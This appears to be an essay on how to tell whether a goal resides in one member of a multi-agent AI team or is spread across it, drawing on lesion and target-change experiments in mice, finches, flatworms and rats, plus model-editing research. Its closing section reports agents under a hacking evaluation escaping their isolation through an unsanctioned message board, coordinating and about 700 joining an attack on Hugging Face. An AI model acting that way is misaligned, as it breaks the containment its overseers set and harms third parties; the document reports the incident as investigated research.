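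Simpler methods had given conflicting answers. Seven mice did much worse the day after surgeons removed V1 on one side, but had largely recovered seven to ten days later. In ten other mice, briefly silencing V1 caused a severe deficit. V1 might have had a permissive role, keeping another area active, and that area might have adjusted after V1 was removed. Or V1 might have had an instructive role, supplying visual information that the mice later learned to get elsewhere. The lesions had also killed neurons in the visual part of the thalamus, which might explain why recovery was incomplete.

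For the main experiment, the researchers gave V1 neurons in 13 mice a protein that suppresses their firing under blue light. In recordings from three mice, brief light reduced activity by 83% and 40 minutes of continuous light reduced it by 76%.

| Stage | When V1 was silent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On 33% of trials, for six daily sessions | The 13 mice needed much more contrast on trials with the light on |
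| 2 | Throughout six daily sessions of about an hour | Detection recovered although V1 was still suppressed |
| 3 | On 33% of trials again; the researchers analysed four of the six sessions | The deficit returned on the first full day (11 mice compared), and by the fourth session it was about as large as at the end of stage 1 (13 mice) |

A transition day, with half a session of each kind, separated the stages. The paper is inconsistent about how fast the mice recovered. The main text says they did significantly better on the first full day of continuous silencing than on the earlier trials with the light on, but the statistics in a figure legend imply the opposite. The evidence that they recovered at all is stronger, because they did significantly better on the sixth day of continuous silencing than on silenced trials at the start of stage 3.

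In the third stage, the mice failed again when V1 was occasionally silenced. If V1 were merely permissive, the other area would by then have adjusted to working without it, so occasional silencing should no longer have mattered. Nor should it have mattered if the mice had permanently switched to another source of information. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 has an instructive role and is the brain's default source for this task. The mice can use another source when V1 is unavailable for long enough, but they go back to relying on V1 once it returns.

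In stage 2, the mice detected the patch about as often in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one. If the other area had adjusted during each session and lost the adjustment overnight because V1 worked normally between sessions, the mice should have begun each session badly.

The transition days further weaken this objection. The mice did not improve significantly during half a session of continuous silencing. Once they had improved, they stayed better from one day to the next, despite many hours of normal V1 activity in between. But when intermittent silencing resumed, a deficit returned within half a session. To explain these results, an adjustment in sensitivity would have had to develop slowly, persist overnight and then disappear in about half an hour.

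About a quarter of V1's activity survived the continuous light, so the mice may have learned to use that weak signal rather than another brain area. The researchers did not identify which other area might have taken over. The protocol is also less informative if the deficit does not return in stage 3, because a permissive role and permanent relearning would both produce that result.

### The same three stages with an orchestrator

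Nobody appears to have run this protocol on a team of AI agents, so I am arguing by analogy. The orchestrator is absent from a random 100 of the first 300 disturbed runs, then from all of the next 100, and then from a random 100 of the final 300. The workers should not be able to tell in advance which runs it will miss, for instance from a list of members. Quintana and colleagues took a similar precaution by using a masking light and an eye patch so that the mice would not notice the blue light.

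| Persistence without the orchestrator in the three blocks | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | Nobody compensates, either because the workers lack something or because they are stuck |
| 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | There is a spare or a fast backup, or the orchestrator never did much steering |
| 0.08, 0.80, 0.80 | The workers learned to manage without the orchestrator and kept the ability |
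| 0.08, 0.80, 0.08 | The workers can manage without it, but depend on it again once it is usually there |

A success rate such as 0.80 for the middle block is an average, so the rate may have changed during the block. If the team failed in most of the first 15 runs and succeeded in nearly all the rest, it learned. If it succeeded at the same rate from the first run of the block, the workers probably already had a rule that takes effect when they can tell the orchestrator will stay away.

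The mice showed the same pattern as the last row, but in a team it is weaker evidence that the leader's role is instructive. Workers can wait for a leader because they expect to hear from it. After many runs without the orchestrator, they may have notes saying to start without a go-ahead. When it returns, they go back to waiting, so they stall whenever it is missing. Persistence would then follow the pattern 0.08, 0.80, 0.08 even though the orchestrator's role was permissive throughout.

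To test what the workers lack without the orchestrator, the experimenter can send them only a go-ahead on the runs in the final block where it is absent. If persistence rises to 0.75, the workers mainly lacked permission. If they start working but still don't reach the outcome, the orchestrator was supplying more than permission, such as the target or reports of errors.

All of this assumes that the workers can carry something from one run to the next. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so an agent that begins every run with an empty conversation and a fresh set of files cannot learn from earlier runs. Persistence should then be the same in all three blocks, apart from chance. A team like this can still have a spare or a backup, and its members can adapt within a run, but the second and third blocks only add more data. If persistence does change between blocks,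 the experimenter should look for something that carried over between runs, such as a plan file that nobody reset.

The experimenter can make the protocol useful for such a team by letting the agents keep a shared record between runs, or by fitting all three stages into one long run. In the second case, the orchestrator would be silent at random moments, then for several hours, then at random moments again, and the agents' conversation history would serve as their memory.

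Suppose that during the long absence worker 4 emerges as a new leader, assigning tasks and ordering repairs, and the team returns to its old outcome. Worker 4 could have pursued the old target only if that target was available somewhere other than in the deleted orchestrator. It may have been in worker 4's instructions, a plan file or old messages, or worker 4 may have worked it out from the half-finished job. The team therefore could keep its target without that particular leader, although it still needed someone to lead.

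The target may still have come from the old orchestrator, which could have passed it on early in the run. The experimenter can check by deleting the orchestrator before it sends any message. If worker 4 still takes charge but steers the team to a different outcome, the target probably came from the orchestrator. If the team still reaches the old outcome, the target was already present in the rest of the team at the start.

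If worker 4 takes over after the leader is deleted, this does not show that the target was spread across the whole team, since worker 4 may have held the only other copy. Deleting worker 4 as well would test this. If worker 3 then takes over and pursues the same outcome, and worker 5 does the same after worker 3 is deleted, either each of them has a copy or they are all reading the same file. Deleting the file would distinguish between these two possibilities.

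## Changing the leader's target instead of removing the leader

Deleting members or files reveals little about why a team reaches one outcome rather than another. To find out, an experimenter can keep every member and change one member's target.

Suppose the six-agent team usually writes reports in English. When the experimenter pastes in paragraphs in other languages, the team translates them into English. The experimenter then edits the orchestrator's instructions to ask for French, and the team starts translating stray paragraphs into French. The choice of language must depend on those instructions. Deleting the orchestrator could not have shown this, because an abandoned, half-translated report looks much the same whichever language was intended.

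### The power switch and the tuning dial

The philosopher James Woodward illustrates the difference with a radio. The power switch starts or stops the sound, and the tuning dial, with the power on, selects one station out of many. Both are causes of what the listener hears, the switch in a permissive role and the dial in an instructive one, but only the dial gives fine control over it. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls this property of a cause *specificity*.

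Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to measure it. The experimenter sets the cause to a value *x* with probability P(*x*) and records the effect *y*. The specificity is the mutual information between the two,

*I* = Σ P(*x*) P(*y*|*x*) log₂ [P(*y*|*x*) / P(*y*)],

added up over every combination of *x* and *y*. It measures, in bits, how much knowing the setting of the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect.

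The experimenter assigns the team's orchestrator one of four target languages at random, each with probability 1/4. If the report always ends up in the assigned language, P(*y*|*x*) is 1 for the matching language and P(*y*) is 1/4. Each of the four matching combinations then contributes 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 0.5 bits, so the specificity is 2 bits. If the report always ends up in English regardless of the orchestrator's target, P(*y*|*x*) and P(*y*) are both 1 for English, so the logarithm and the specificity are both zero. The specificity would still be zero even if deleting the orchestrator ended all persistence.

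In an intermediate case, the team always produces English when English is the target, but for any other target it produces the assigned language half the time and English the other half. English then appears in 62.5% of all runs and each other language in 12.5%. Knowing the target reduces the uncertainty about the outcome from 1.55 bits to 0.75 bits on average, so the specificity is 0.80 bits.

The same formula works for deletion, which has only two settings and so can yield at most 1 bit. If the orchestrator is present in half the runs, and persistence is 0.90 with it and 0.08 without it, deletion yields 0.56 bits. That information concerns only whether the team reaches its usual outcome, not which outcome that is.

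The experimenter has to assign the targets, not just observe them. In ordinary use, someone who wants a report in French might tell both the orchestrator and the workers. The outcome would then match the orchestrator's target even if the workers ignored the orchestrator.

The score also depends on how often each target comes up, and Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined until someone fixes those probabilities. If the orchestrator received English in 97% of runs and each of the other three languages in 1%, a team that always obeyed would score only 0.24 bits. The formula also counts any regular dependence of outcome on target. If the languages were equally likely, a team that always swapped French and German would still score 2 bits, so experimenters should report the full table of targets and outcomes with the score.

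Comparing the scores of two causes can also mislead. For example, a radio might have four stations, with its dial and power switch both set at random, so that the power is off half the time. The switch's position gives 1 bit of information about the output, because it reveals whether there is any sound. The dial's position gives 2 bits when the power is on and none when it is off, which also averages 1 bit. Brett Calcott, one of Griffiths's co-authors, has argued that comparing specificities in this way cannot separate permissive from instructive causes. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* responds by combining mutual information with a second measure. A simpler precaution for a team, equivalent to leaving the radio on, is to score only runs in which every member is present and every worker has its go-ahead.

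### A brain area that starts the song

Uva, a small area of the zebra finch thalamus, sends signals to the song area HVC, as Nif does. A finch usually sings a few introductory notes and then repeats its *motif*, a fixed sequence of syllables, several times. In earlier experiments, electrical stimulation of Uva had cut songs off between syllables, and lesions in and around Uva had abolished courtship song. These results suggested that HVC needed a signal from Uva to move from one syllable to the next.

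Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, using light-sensitive proteins to excite only the Uva neurons that connect to HVC. The song continued unaffected in about 99% of trials. When they excited the surrounding thalamus as well, the motif stopped in 91% of trials, but the birds also froze briefly and blinked, even when they were not singing. The researchers suspect that the older electrical stimulation had spread to neighbouring tissue and set off a similar visual reaction.

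Birds whose Uva was silenced in the middle of a motif still finished it, but were less likely to start another. A toxin that blocked the output of the same neurons had a similar effect. The birds increasingly failed to get past their introductory notes, but when they did start the motif, they sang all its syllables accurately.

Trusel and colleagues injected 13 birds with chemicals that kill neurons but do less damage to the fibres passing between them. Birds that lost nearly 90% of Uva but kept the surrounding tissue sang their motif again within about a week, while birds that kept nearly 90% of Uva but lost the surrounding tissue could no longer sing it. Earlier researchers had therefore probably blamed Uva for some song loss caused by damage to the surrounding tissue, which helps to explain why they reached a different conclusion.

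Trusel and colleagues conclude that Uva allows the motif to start but does not set the order of its syllables. The excitation experiment alone would be weak evidence for this, because making many neurons fire together does not give them a different message. The silencing experiment is more convincing, because a bird that completes its motif while Uva is silent can hardly be taking each syllable from Uva.

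### Flatworms that rebuild a different body

A planarian flatworm can regrow whatever is missing after being cut up, and it stops once the normal body is complete. Its apparent goal is a body with one head and one tail. Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University changed that goal without removing any type of cell or altering the worm's genes.

Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the middle pieces in octanol for three days (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017). Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. Of nearly 600 pieces, 25% grew a head at each end, 72% grew into normal-looking worms, and about 3% became eyeless and shapeless.

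The researchers at first took the normal-looking worms for ones that the drug had failed to affect. They then cut them again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first operation, although octanol leaves the tissue within a day. This time 23% of 155 normal-looking worms grew two heads, which untreated worms cut in this way never do. All 100 of the two-headed worms that the researchers recut grew two heads again. (An earlier study by Oviedo and colleagues had already found that two-headed worms stay two-headed, according to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*.)

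The normal-looking worms matched untreated ones in their tissues, the distribution of their dividing stem cells and the activity of several genes that mark heads and tails. The only difference that Durant and colleagues found was that the cells at the surface of the tail had a voltage resembling that of a head. The researchers then recut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that shifts cell voltage the other way. Of these, 34% grew back with one head, and those worms continued to do so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms in the comparison group stayed two-headed.

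Durant described the altered plan as "stored in the bioelectric networks" of seemingly normal worms (Tufts University, *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury*, 2017). The evidence is good but incomplete. The drug experiment shows that changing the voltage can change the plan, although about two thirds of the worms kept two heads. The voltage measurements cover only the outermost cells. They also focus on worms that went on to grow two heads, so they don't show that voltage predicts which worms will do so. Something else in the cells might help preserve the plan.

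Both treatments changed which body the worm rebuilt and left its ability to rebuild intact, as a change of target should. No deletion could have produced this result. The first round of regrowth showed much less of the change than the second. If half the pieces had gone into octanol and half into water, the specificity of the treatment for the number of heads in that first round would have been only about 0.14 bits, because most treated worms still grew one head. The score would have missed the change in the treated worms that looked normal.

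By analogy, an experimenter should disturb a team a second time after restoring the orchestrator's original target. For example, the orchestrator might ask for French for an hour and then go back to English. If the team still translates stray paragraphs into French a day later, a copy of the temporary target must have survived outside the orchestrator, perhaps in a plan file or in the workers' message histories.

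### When the leader only passes the target on

An orchestrator can score the full 2 bits by only delivering the goal, for example by copying the user's instruction into a message for each worker. If the experimenter changes "English" to "French" as the instruction passes through the orchestrator, the team will write in French every time.

Most leaders get their targets from someone else, so the fact that the user supplied the target doesn't settle whether the goal resides in the orchestrator. A thermostat gets its target from the person who sets it, but keeps comparing the room's temperature with that target after the person has left. To find out whether the orchestrator is more like the thermostat or the postal worker, the experimenter has to change some copies of the target so that they differ from the others.

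Every copy starts as English. Halfway through the run, the experimenter changes only one copy to French and then disturbs the team. The table gives the language the report should end up in.

| Copy changed to French | If the orchestrator keeps forwarding the user's request | If the orchestrator steers by its own copy | If the workers steer by their own copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | French | English | English |
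| The orchestrator's copy | English | French | English |
| The workers' copies | English | English | French |

Changing the user's request while the orchestrator's copy stays fixed is the most direct check for a relay. If the report switches to French, some member is still reading the request, and the logs should show which one. If the report stays in English, the team no longer depends on the request, but either the orchestrator or the workers could now hold the target. Changing their copies separately distinguishes the two cases. An orchestrator that forwarded the request once, at the start, would produce the pattern in the last column.

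In a real team, a worker that notices a contradiction may ask the orchestrator about it, and the orchestrator may ask the user. These messages also show whose copy of the goal the members treat as authoritative.

The experimenter can also give one worker a false instruction and see who corrects the resulting work. Suppose Worker 3 is told to write in French while everyone else's target remains English. In 100 runs, the orchestrator might object first in 81 and another worker in 11, with nobody objecting in the other 8. An orchestrator that only relayed work would have passed the French paragraphs along without objecting.

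This result would show that the orchestrator checks the work against a target, but not whether it holds that target itself or looks it up in a plan file each time. The experimenter can repeat the test with the orchestrator's own copy set to German and the plan file left at English. If the orchestrator now asks worker 3 for German, it is using its own copy. If it asks for English, it is using the file, and the target is stored outside the orchestrator.

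### Exchanging two leaders

Another test uses two teams that do the same kind of work, one aiming to produce reports in English and the other in French. Halfway through, the experimenter swaps their orchestrators. Each orchestrator keeps its instructions, private notes and message history, while the users' requests, plan files and workers stay with their original teams. The experimenter then disturbs both teams.

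If the outcome moves with the leader, the team that began in English ends in French, and the other team ends in English. Both teams would keep their original languages if the orchestrators only relayed the request they found in their new team, or if the workers held the target. Exchanging the leaders cannot distinguish between these two explanations, but changing the user's request can.

Suppose the experimenter swaps leaders within 50 pairs of teams. Of the 100 teams, 84 finish in the new leader's language, 10 keep their old one, and 6 finish in neither. This would be strong evidence that something the new leader brought can determine the outcome. The experimenter should also swap leaders within pairs of teams that both aim for English. If many of those teams fail to finish, changing the leader is itself disruptive, and some failures in the main experiment may be unrelated to the target.

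To narrow the result down, the experimenter might exchange only the instructions, or only the message histories, and see whether the outcome still moves. If the outcome moves with the leader when the exchange happens in the first ten minutes, but stays with the team when it happens after an hour, the workers have probably picked up the target by then.

These tests for a team are proposals based on argument. The planarian experiments changed a target but exchanged nothing between worms.

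### Where an edit works and where a fact was stored

The outcome may follow the leader's new target even if the team's original target was not located in the leader. Research on language models gives a reason for this caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where a model seemed to store a fact with where an edit changed that fact most successfully.

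The researchers located facts with a method called *causal tracing*. A model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. They add noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. They then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers that bring back the most probability seem to carry the fact.

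ROME edits a fact by rewriting weights in a single layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect is largest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

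One reason to be careful with these figures is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods, as well as erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than about 3% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

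Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing may still be right about where the model carries the fact, but that is a separate question from where to intervene. They tested only short factual sentences and fairly small models, so they leave open whether the same holds for other kinds of knowledge.

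Later work strengthens the warning in one respect. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model that seemed to encode truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful than a simple edit to randomly chosen heads did, and the difference was far too large to be chance. They then searched for the best possible edit at each location. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as retraining across all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often did too. Five of 24 randomly picked heads worked as well when edited alone, and none of the five had looked promising beforehand.

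Tracing may still find roughly the right region. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) examined models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Averaged over many facts, tracing and editing both pointed to the early and middle layers. The two ranges overlapped but were not quite the same, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by measuring the edits directly. This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, because they asked whether tracing could identify the best layer for each individual fact.

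*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) found a similar gap between temporary and permanent changes to agents. It studied five models that often asked for clarification when a request was already clear. Adjusting each model's internal activity at one particular depth turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions. Random adjustments almost never did, but they were not the best possible adjustments, so Wang and Veitch's objection still applies. Retraining only the layers around that depth to make the fix permanent worked reliably in just one model. Ordinary retraining did better in three, and the results for the fifth were unstable. The rule that Zavattari and colleagues had written down for predicting which models would respond well failed, and so did a revised rule.

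In four of the five models, the internal activity also correctly indicated that the request was clear, but changing that activity had no effect on whether the model asked for clarification. Likewise, an agent may have the target in its notes without using it, so finding a copy there doesn't show that the copy guides the team.

In the six-agent team, the experimenter should change every member's target in turn, not just the orchestrator's. Each worker's new instruction should be worded as forcefully as possible, since weak wording would make the orchestrator look special merely because the workers' instructions were weak. At 100 runs per worker, testing the five workers takes 500 runs. If the orchestrator scores 1.9 bits and no worker scores above 0.1, the outcome depends far more on the orchestrator's target than on any single worker's.

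If worker 5, which proofreads the report last, also scores 1.9 bits, the experimenter can set the outcome from either position but can't tell from either score where the original target was. Worker 5 may score this high only because its position lets it overwrite the others' work. The drift test is then a better guide, as long as both agents keep their original targets, because it shows which of them was already keeping the work in English.

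## What a distributed goal would look like under removal

Calling a team's goal "distributed" when no single member seems to hold it explains very little on its own, because no removal could count against the claim. If the team survives the loss of its leader, people can say that the other members kept the goal, and if it collapses, they can say that the loss broke up the whole that had the goal.

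The hypothesis becomes testable once someone specifies which parts must remain for the team to keep returning to its outcome. At least four versions of it are worth setting beside the hypothesis that the leader holds the goal:

- The leader holds the goal. The orchestrator has the only copy of the target and steers by it. The team should keep its goal whichever workers leave, as long as enough remain to do the work.
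- Every member has a full copy. Any of them could notice a deviation and correct it, so the goal should survive until the last member has gone.
- The goal needs a threshold of members. The team corrects an error only if, say, three members agree that it is one. It should matter how many members leave, but not which.
- The goal exists only in the combination. No member has the target, which results from how their contributions or votes combine. The two workers who kept a draft at ten pages, though neither aimed for that length, are an example. Losing one contributor can be enough to end it.
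- A shared record holds the goal. The target is in a plan file or on a message board that the members consult. Any member is replaceable, but the record is not.

A real team can mix these, for instance by having one copy of the target in the orchestrator's instructions and another in a file.

### How many members are left

Suppose that each of the five workers independently notices an error with probability 0.9 and votes to repair it, and that a repair needs at least three votes. With *n* workers left, the probability of a repair is

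P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × 0.9^*j* × 0.1^(*n*−*j*), added up from *j* = 3 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* workers out of *n*. For five workers this gives 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991. The table compares this team with one in which a single vote is enough, as it would be if every worker had a full copy and could act on it, and with one that needs all five votes.

| Workers removed | One vote needed | Three votes needed | Five votes needed |
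|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99999 | 0.991 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.948 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who removed only one worker from the three-vote team would see persistence fall from 0.991 to 0.948. With 100 runs in each condition, this drop is less than two standard errors, so the experimenter might well conclude that the worker made no difference. The same would happen with each of the other four workers, yet removing any three ends persistence completely.

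There are ten ways to remove three of the five workers, and all ten should have this effect. If the team carried on as usual after losing workers 1, 2 and 3, it would not be a three-vote team. The threshold hypothesis can therefore be proved wrong, unlike the claim that the goal is simply "distributed".

The gentle slope before the collapse depends on the workers making their mistakes independently. Agents that run on the same language model may well overlook the same errors. In the extreme case, all five notice an error 90% of the time and otherwise all miss it. Persistence is then 0.90 with five, four or three workers and zero with two. The sudden drop is therefore better evidence of a threshold than the slope is.

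Even the drop might occur only because two workers are too few to finish the job in time. If two workers can complete a control task that takes as much work, that is probably not the reason.

### Gradual decline in rats

A steady decline as parts are removed seems to indicate that a function is spread over all of them. Karl Lashley removed cortex from rats and came to think that the amount of tissue mattered more than its location. He expressed this as two principles. *Equipotentiality* is the apparent ability of any intact part to take over what other parts did before they were destroyed. *Mass action* is a loss of efficiency in proportion to the extent of the damage. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* presents mass action as a limit on equipotentiality. If both principles held for a team, it would lose efficiency in proportion to the number of members who left, whichever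 members they were.

In the 1930s Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, compared 127 rats with damaged cortex and 60 undamaged ones. They trained nearly all of them in a maze with eight blind alleys, and 47 of the damaged rats had not mastered it when training ended. Not counting the first run, undamaged rats made an average of 33 errors during training. Rats that had lost less than 10% of the cortex made 53, those that had lost 10% to 19% made 143, and those that had lost 30% to 39% made 449. On the curve they fitted to the data, errors double with roughly every further tenth of the cortex destroyed. They found no lesion size at which the damage suddenly began to matter.

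The location of the damage seemed to make little difference. Lashley and Wiley selected rats whose damage lay mostly in one area and averaged about 16% of the cortex. Rats with damage to the motor area made 154 errors, compared with 173 for the area for touch and body sense and 157 for the visual area. But rats with damage to the auditory area made only 92, and each group had just 11 to 14 animals. Lashley and Wiley called their data inconclusive on whether all areas are exactly equivalent.

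The standard objection is that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. Suppose that four brain areas each handle one of these kinds of cue, and that destroying any one area adds 100 errors while destroying any two adds 200. Both of Lashley's principles would then appear to hold, even though each kind of cue is handled in one fixed area.

Lashley and Wiley had considered a similar possibility, that one rat might rely mainly on sight and another on the feel of its movements. They replied that depriving rats of a sense harms maze learning much less than destroying the cortical area for that sense. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the visual area contributes only sight, but it doesn't rule out that the area also does some other specific job the maze requires. They mention that possibility and set it aside for lack of direct evidence.

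The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated Lashley's experiment in 1931 and questioned whether learning a maze was a fair test of a rat's intelligence, according to Gruevska's *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* (2022). By 1950, according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), Lashley himself held that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, a more restrained position than the view that any part of the cortex can do anything.

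Individual rats also varied widely around these averages. One rat that lost 19.6% of its cortex made 30 errors in the eight-alley maze, slightly fewer than the average undamaged rat, while another that lost 20.7% made 648. Lashley and Wiley could match almost every rat that did surprisingly well with one that had practically the same lesion and did poorly, and they found no anatomical explanation for the difference.

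Averaging can produce a smooth decline in a team even if one agent holds the whole goal. Suppose only the orchestrator has the target, and persistence is 0.90 when it is present and zero when it is absent. If the experimenter removes *m* of the six agents at random and averages over many such choices, the orchestrator survives with probability 1 − *m*/6. Average persistence is then 0.90 × (1 − *m*/6), or 0.75 after one removal, 0.60 after two and 0.45 after three, which looks just like mass action. Sorting the runs by whether the orchestrator was present would show that persistence depends on it alone, so experimenters should report the result for each set of removed members as well as the average for each number removed.

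### A target that no member has

Lesion inference fails most completely when the target exists only in a combination of what the members hold. Suppose the target is the language three workers should use, coded as 0 for English and 1 for French. The *exclusive-or* of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose worker 1's bit and tosses it again for worker 2's. The experimenter then gives worker 3 whichever bit makes the exclusive-or of all three equal to the target. The workers have to combine their bits, which cryptographers call shares, to find out which language to use.

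| Target | Possible shares of workers 1, 2 and 3, all equally likely |
|---|---|
| English (0) | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| French (1) | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

Worker 1's share is 1 in two of the four English cases and two of the four French cases, so it carries no information about the target. The same is true of the other two shares. Two workers who combine their shares also learn nothing, because each possible pair of bits occurs once in each row. All three shares together determine the language.

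If the experimenter deletes any one of the three workers, the other two can only guess, and they will be right half the time. Lesion inference would therefore put the whole target in each worker, even though none of them has any of it.

In this example, the conclusion is false only because the locality assumption fails. Under that assumption, a part performed whatever function its loss abolishes. The premises about the measurements and the intact workers are all true. The removal was clean, the remaining workers functioned exactly as before, and nobody compensated.

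Worker 1's share is no more than a coin toss by itself, and it doesn't indicate whether the target language is English or French. Only someone who already knows the other two shares can work out the language from it. A defender of lesion inference might therefore answer, with some justification, that worker 1 holds a third of the target, but that third is uninformative without the rest.

Changing one member's target is usually more informative than deleting the member, but it too can mislead here. If the other shares stay fixed, flipping worker 1's bit switches the language every time, so worker 1 scores a full bit of specificity, the highest possible score with two languages. If the experimenter also randomizes the other two shares, worker 1's score drops to zero. A high score that vanishes when the other members' shares vary is a sign that the target is in the combination of shares.

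A team is unlikely to split its target this way by accident, although cryptographers do it on purpose to protect keys. The ten-page draft is a more natural case. If the worker who cuts a tenth leaves, the draft grows by a page every round without limit, and if the worker who adds a page leaves, it shrinks toward nothing. If both stay but the one who cuts starts cutting a fifth, the draft settles at 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 pages. Each worker's habit affects the final length and so carries some information about it, unlike a single share of a split target, but neither worker is aiming for a particular length.

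### When the voting rule decides

A voting rule can also give a group an aim that most of its members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have written about the *discursive dilemma*, in which a group reaches different conclusions depending on whether it votes on the reasons or on the conclusion. In the following version, three workers consider a paragraph, and each favours a repair only if it thinks the paragraph is wrong and such a mistake would be worth fixing.

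| | Is the paragraph wrong? | Would it be worth fixing? | Repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Worker 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team votes on the two questions separately and acts when both get a majority, it repairs the paragraph even though two of its three members oppose the repair. If it votes on the repair itself, it leaves the paragraph alone. An observer who watched a team vote on the questions and repair paragraph after paragraph would think the team had an aim that only worker 1 shares.

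If a tie counts as a no and the remaining workers keep voting on the two questions, removing any one worker stops the repairs. Without worker 1, both questions are tied. Without worker 2, the remaining workers are split on whether the paragraph is wrong, and without worker 3, they are split on whether it would be worth fixing. Workers 2 and 3 are therefore each necessary for a repair that both of them oppose.

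If a tie counts as a yes, the repairs continue whoever leaves, even when only workers 2 and 3 remain, neither of whom is in favour. Changing the tie-breaking rule, which could never apply with three voters, therefore reverses the results of the removals.

A more informative test keeps all three workers and changes the voting rule. If they vote directly on whether to make the repair, the repairs stop, even though the workers and their opinions are unchanged. The group's aim therefore depends on how the opinions are counted. It also depends on the opinions themselves, since three workers who answered no to every question would repair nothing under either rule.

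### Looking for group-level structure without removing anyone

Some researchers look for such combinations directly, in records of group behavior. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden total. The agents cannot communicate and do not know the size of their group. After each round they learn only whether their sum was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the sum swings back and forth past the hidden total, so they have to respond differently from one another.

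Riedl's test looks for *synergy*, which is information that several agents provide jointly and none provides alone. For two agents, the information that their current guesses give about their next ones splits into four parts:

total = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + shared by both + synergy.

If a target is the exclusive-or of two random bits, the first three parts are zero and the synergy is one bit. Another of Riedl's measures concerns the whole group. Let *V* be the group's error in a round and *X*ₖ the guess of agent *k*. The score is

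*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next),

where *I* is mutual information. A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do, even added together.

Random patterns can produce positive scores in short games, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One kind of shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke the alignment between agents.

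Each of three conditions had 200 groups. In the first, agents had only the rules of the game. In the second, they also had an invented personality. In the third, they had a personality and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl found synergy in all three conditions, but the guesses of three agents together reliably carried information about the group's next error only in the third. Even then, three agents were no more informative than the best pair among them. Groups succeeded about equally often in all three conditions.

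The evidence is much better for large samples of groups than for any one group. Only about 3.5% of the individual groups had a significant whole-group score at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce, but the result became highly significant when Riedl pooled the groups. The score is therefore not reliable for diagnosing a single team.

Synergy is also different from a distributed goal. Every agent's prompt contained the aim of matching the number, and the program that gave the feedback held the number itself. Together, the agents developed a way of coordinating. Riedl used one simple task and did not remove any agents. An interesting next test would be to remove one halfway through a game. The sum would fall, the feedback would change to "too low", and the other nine might make up the difference without detecting the removal.

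### A message board with 1,200 users

The best-documented case of a shared record among AI agents arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

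The agents had no appointed leader, though some took on leading roles. The founder of the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a larger remaining budget arrived, and the founder handed over its notes. While it was active, this successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Different agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

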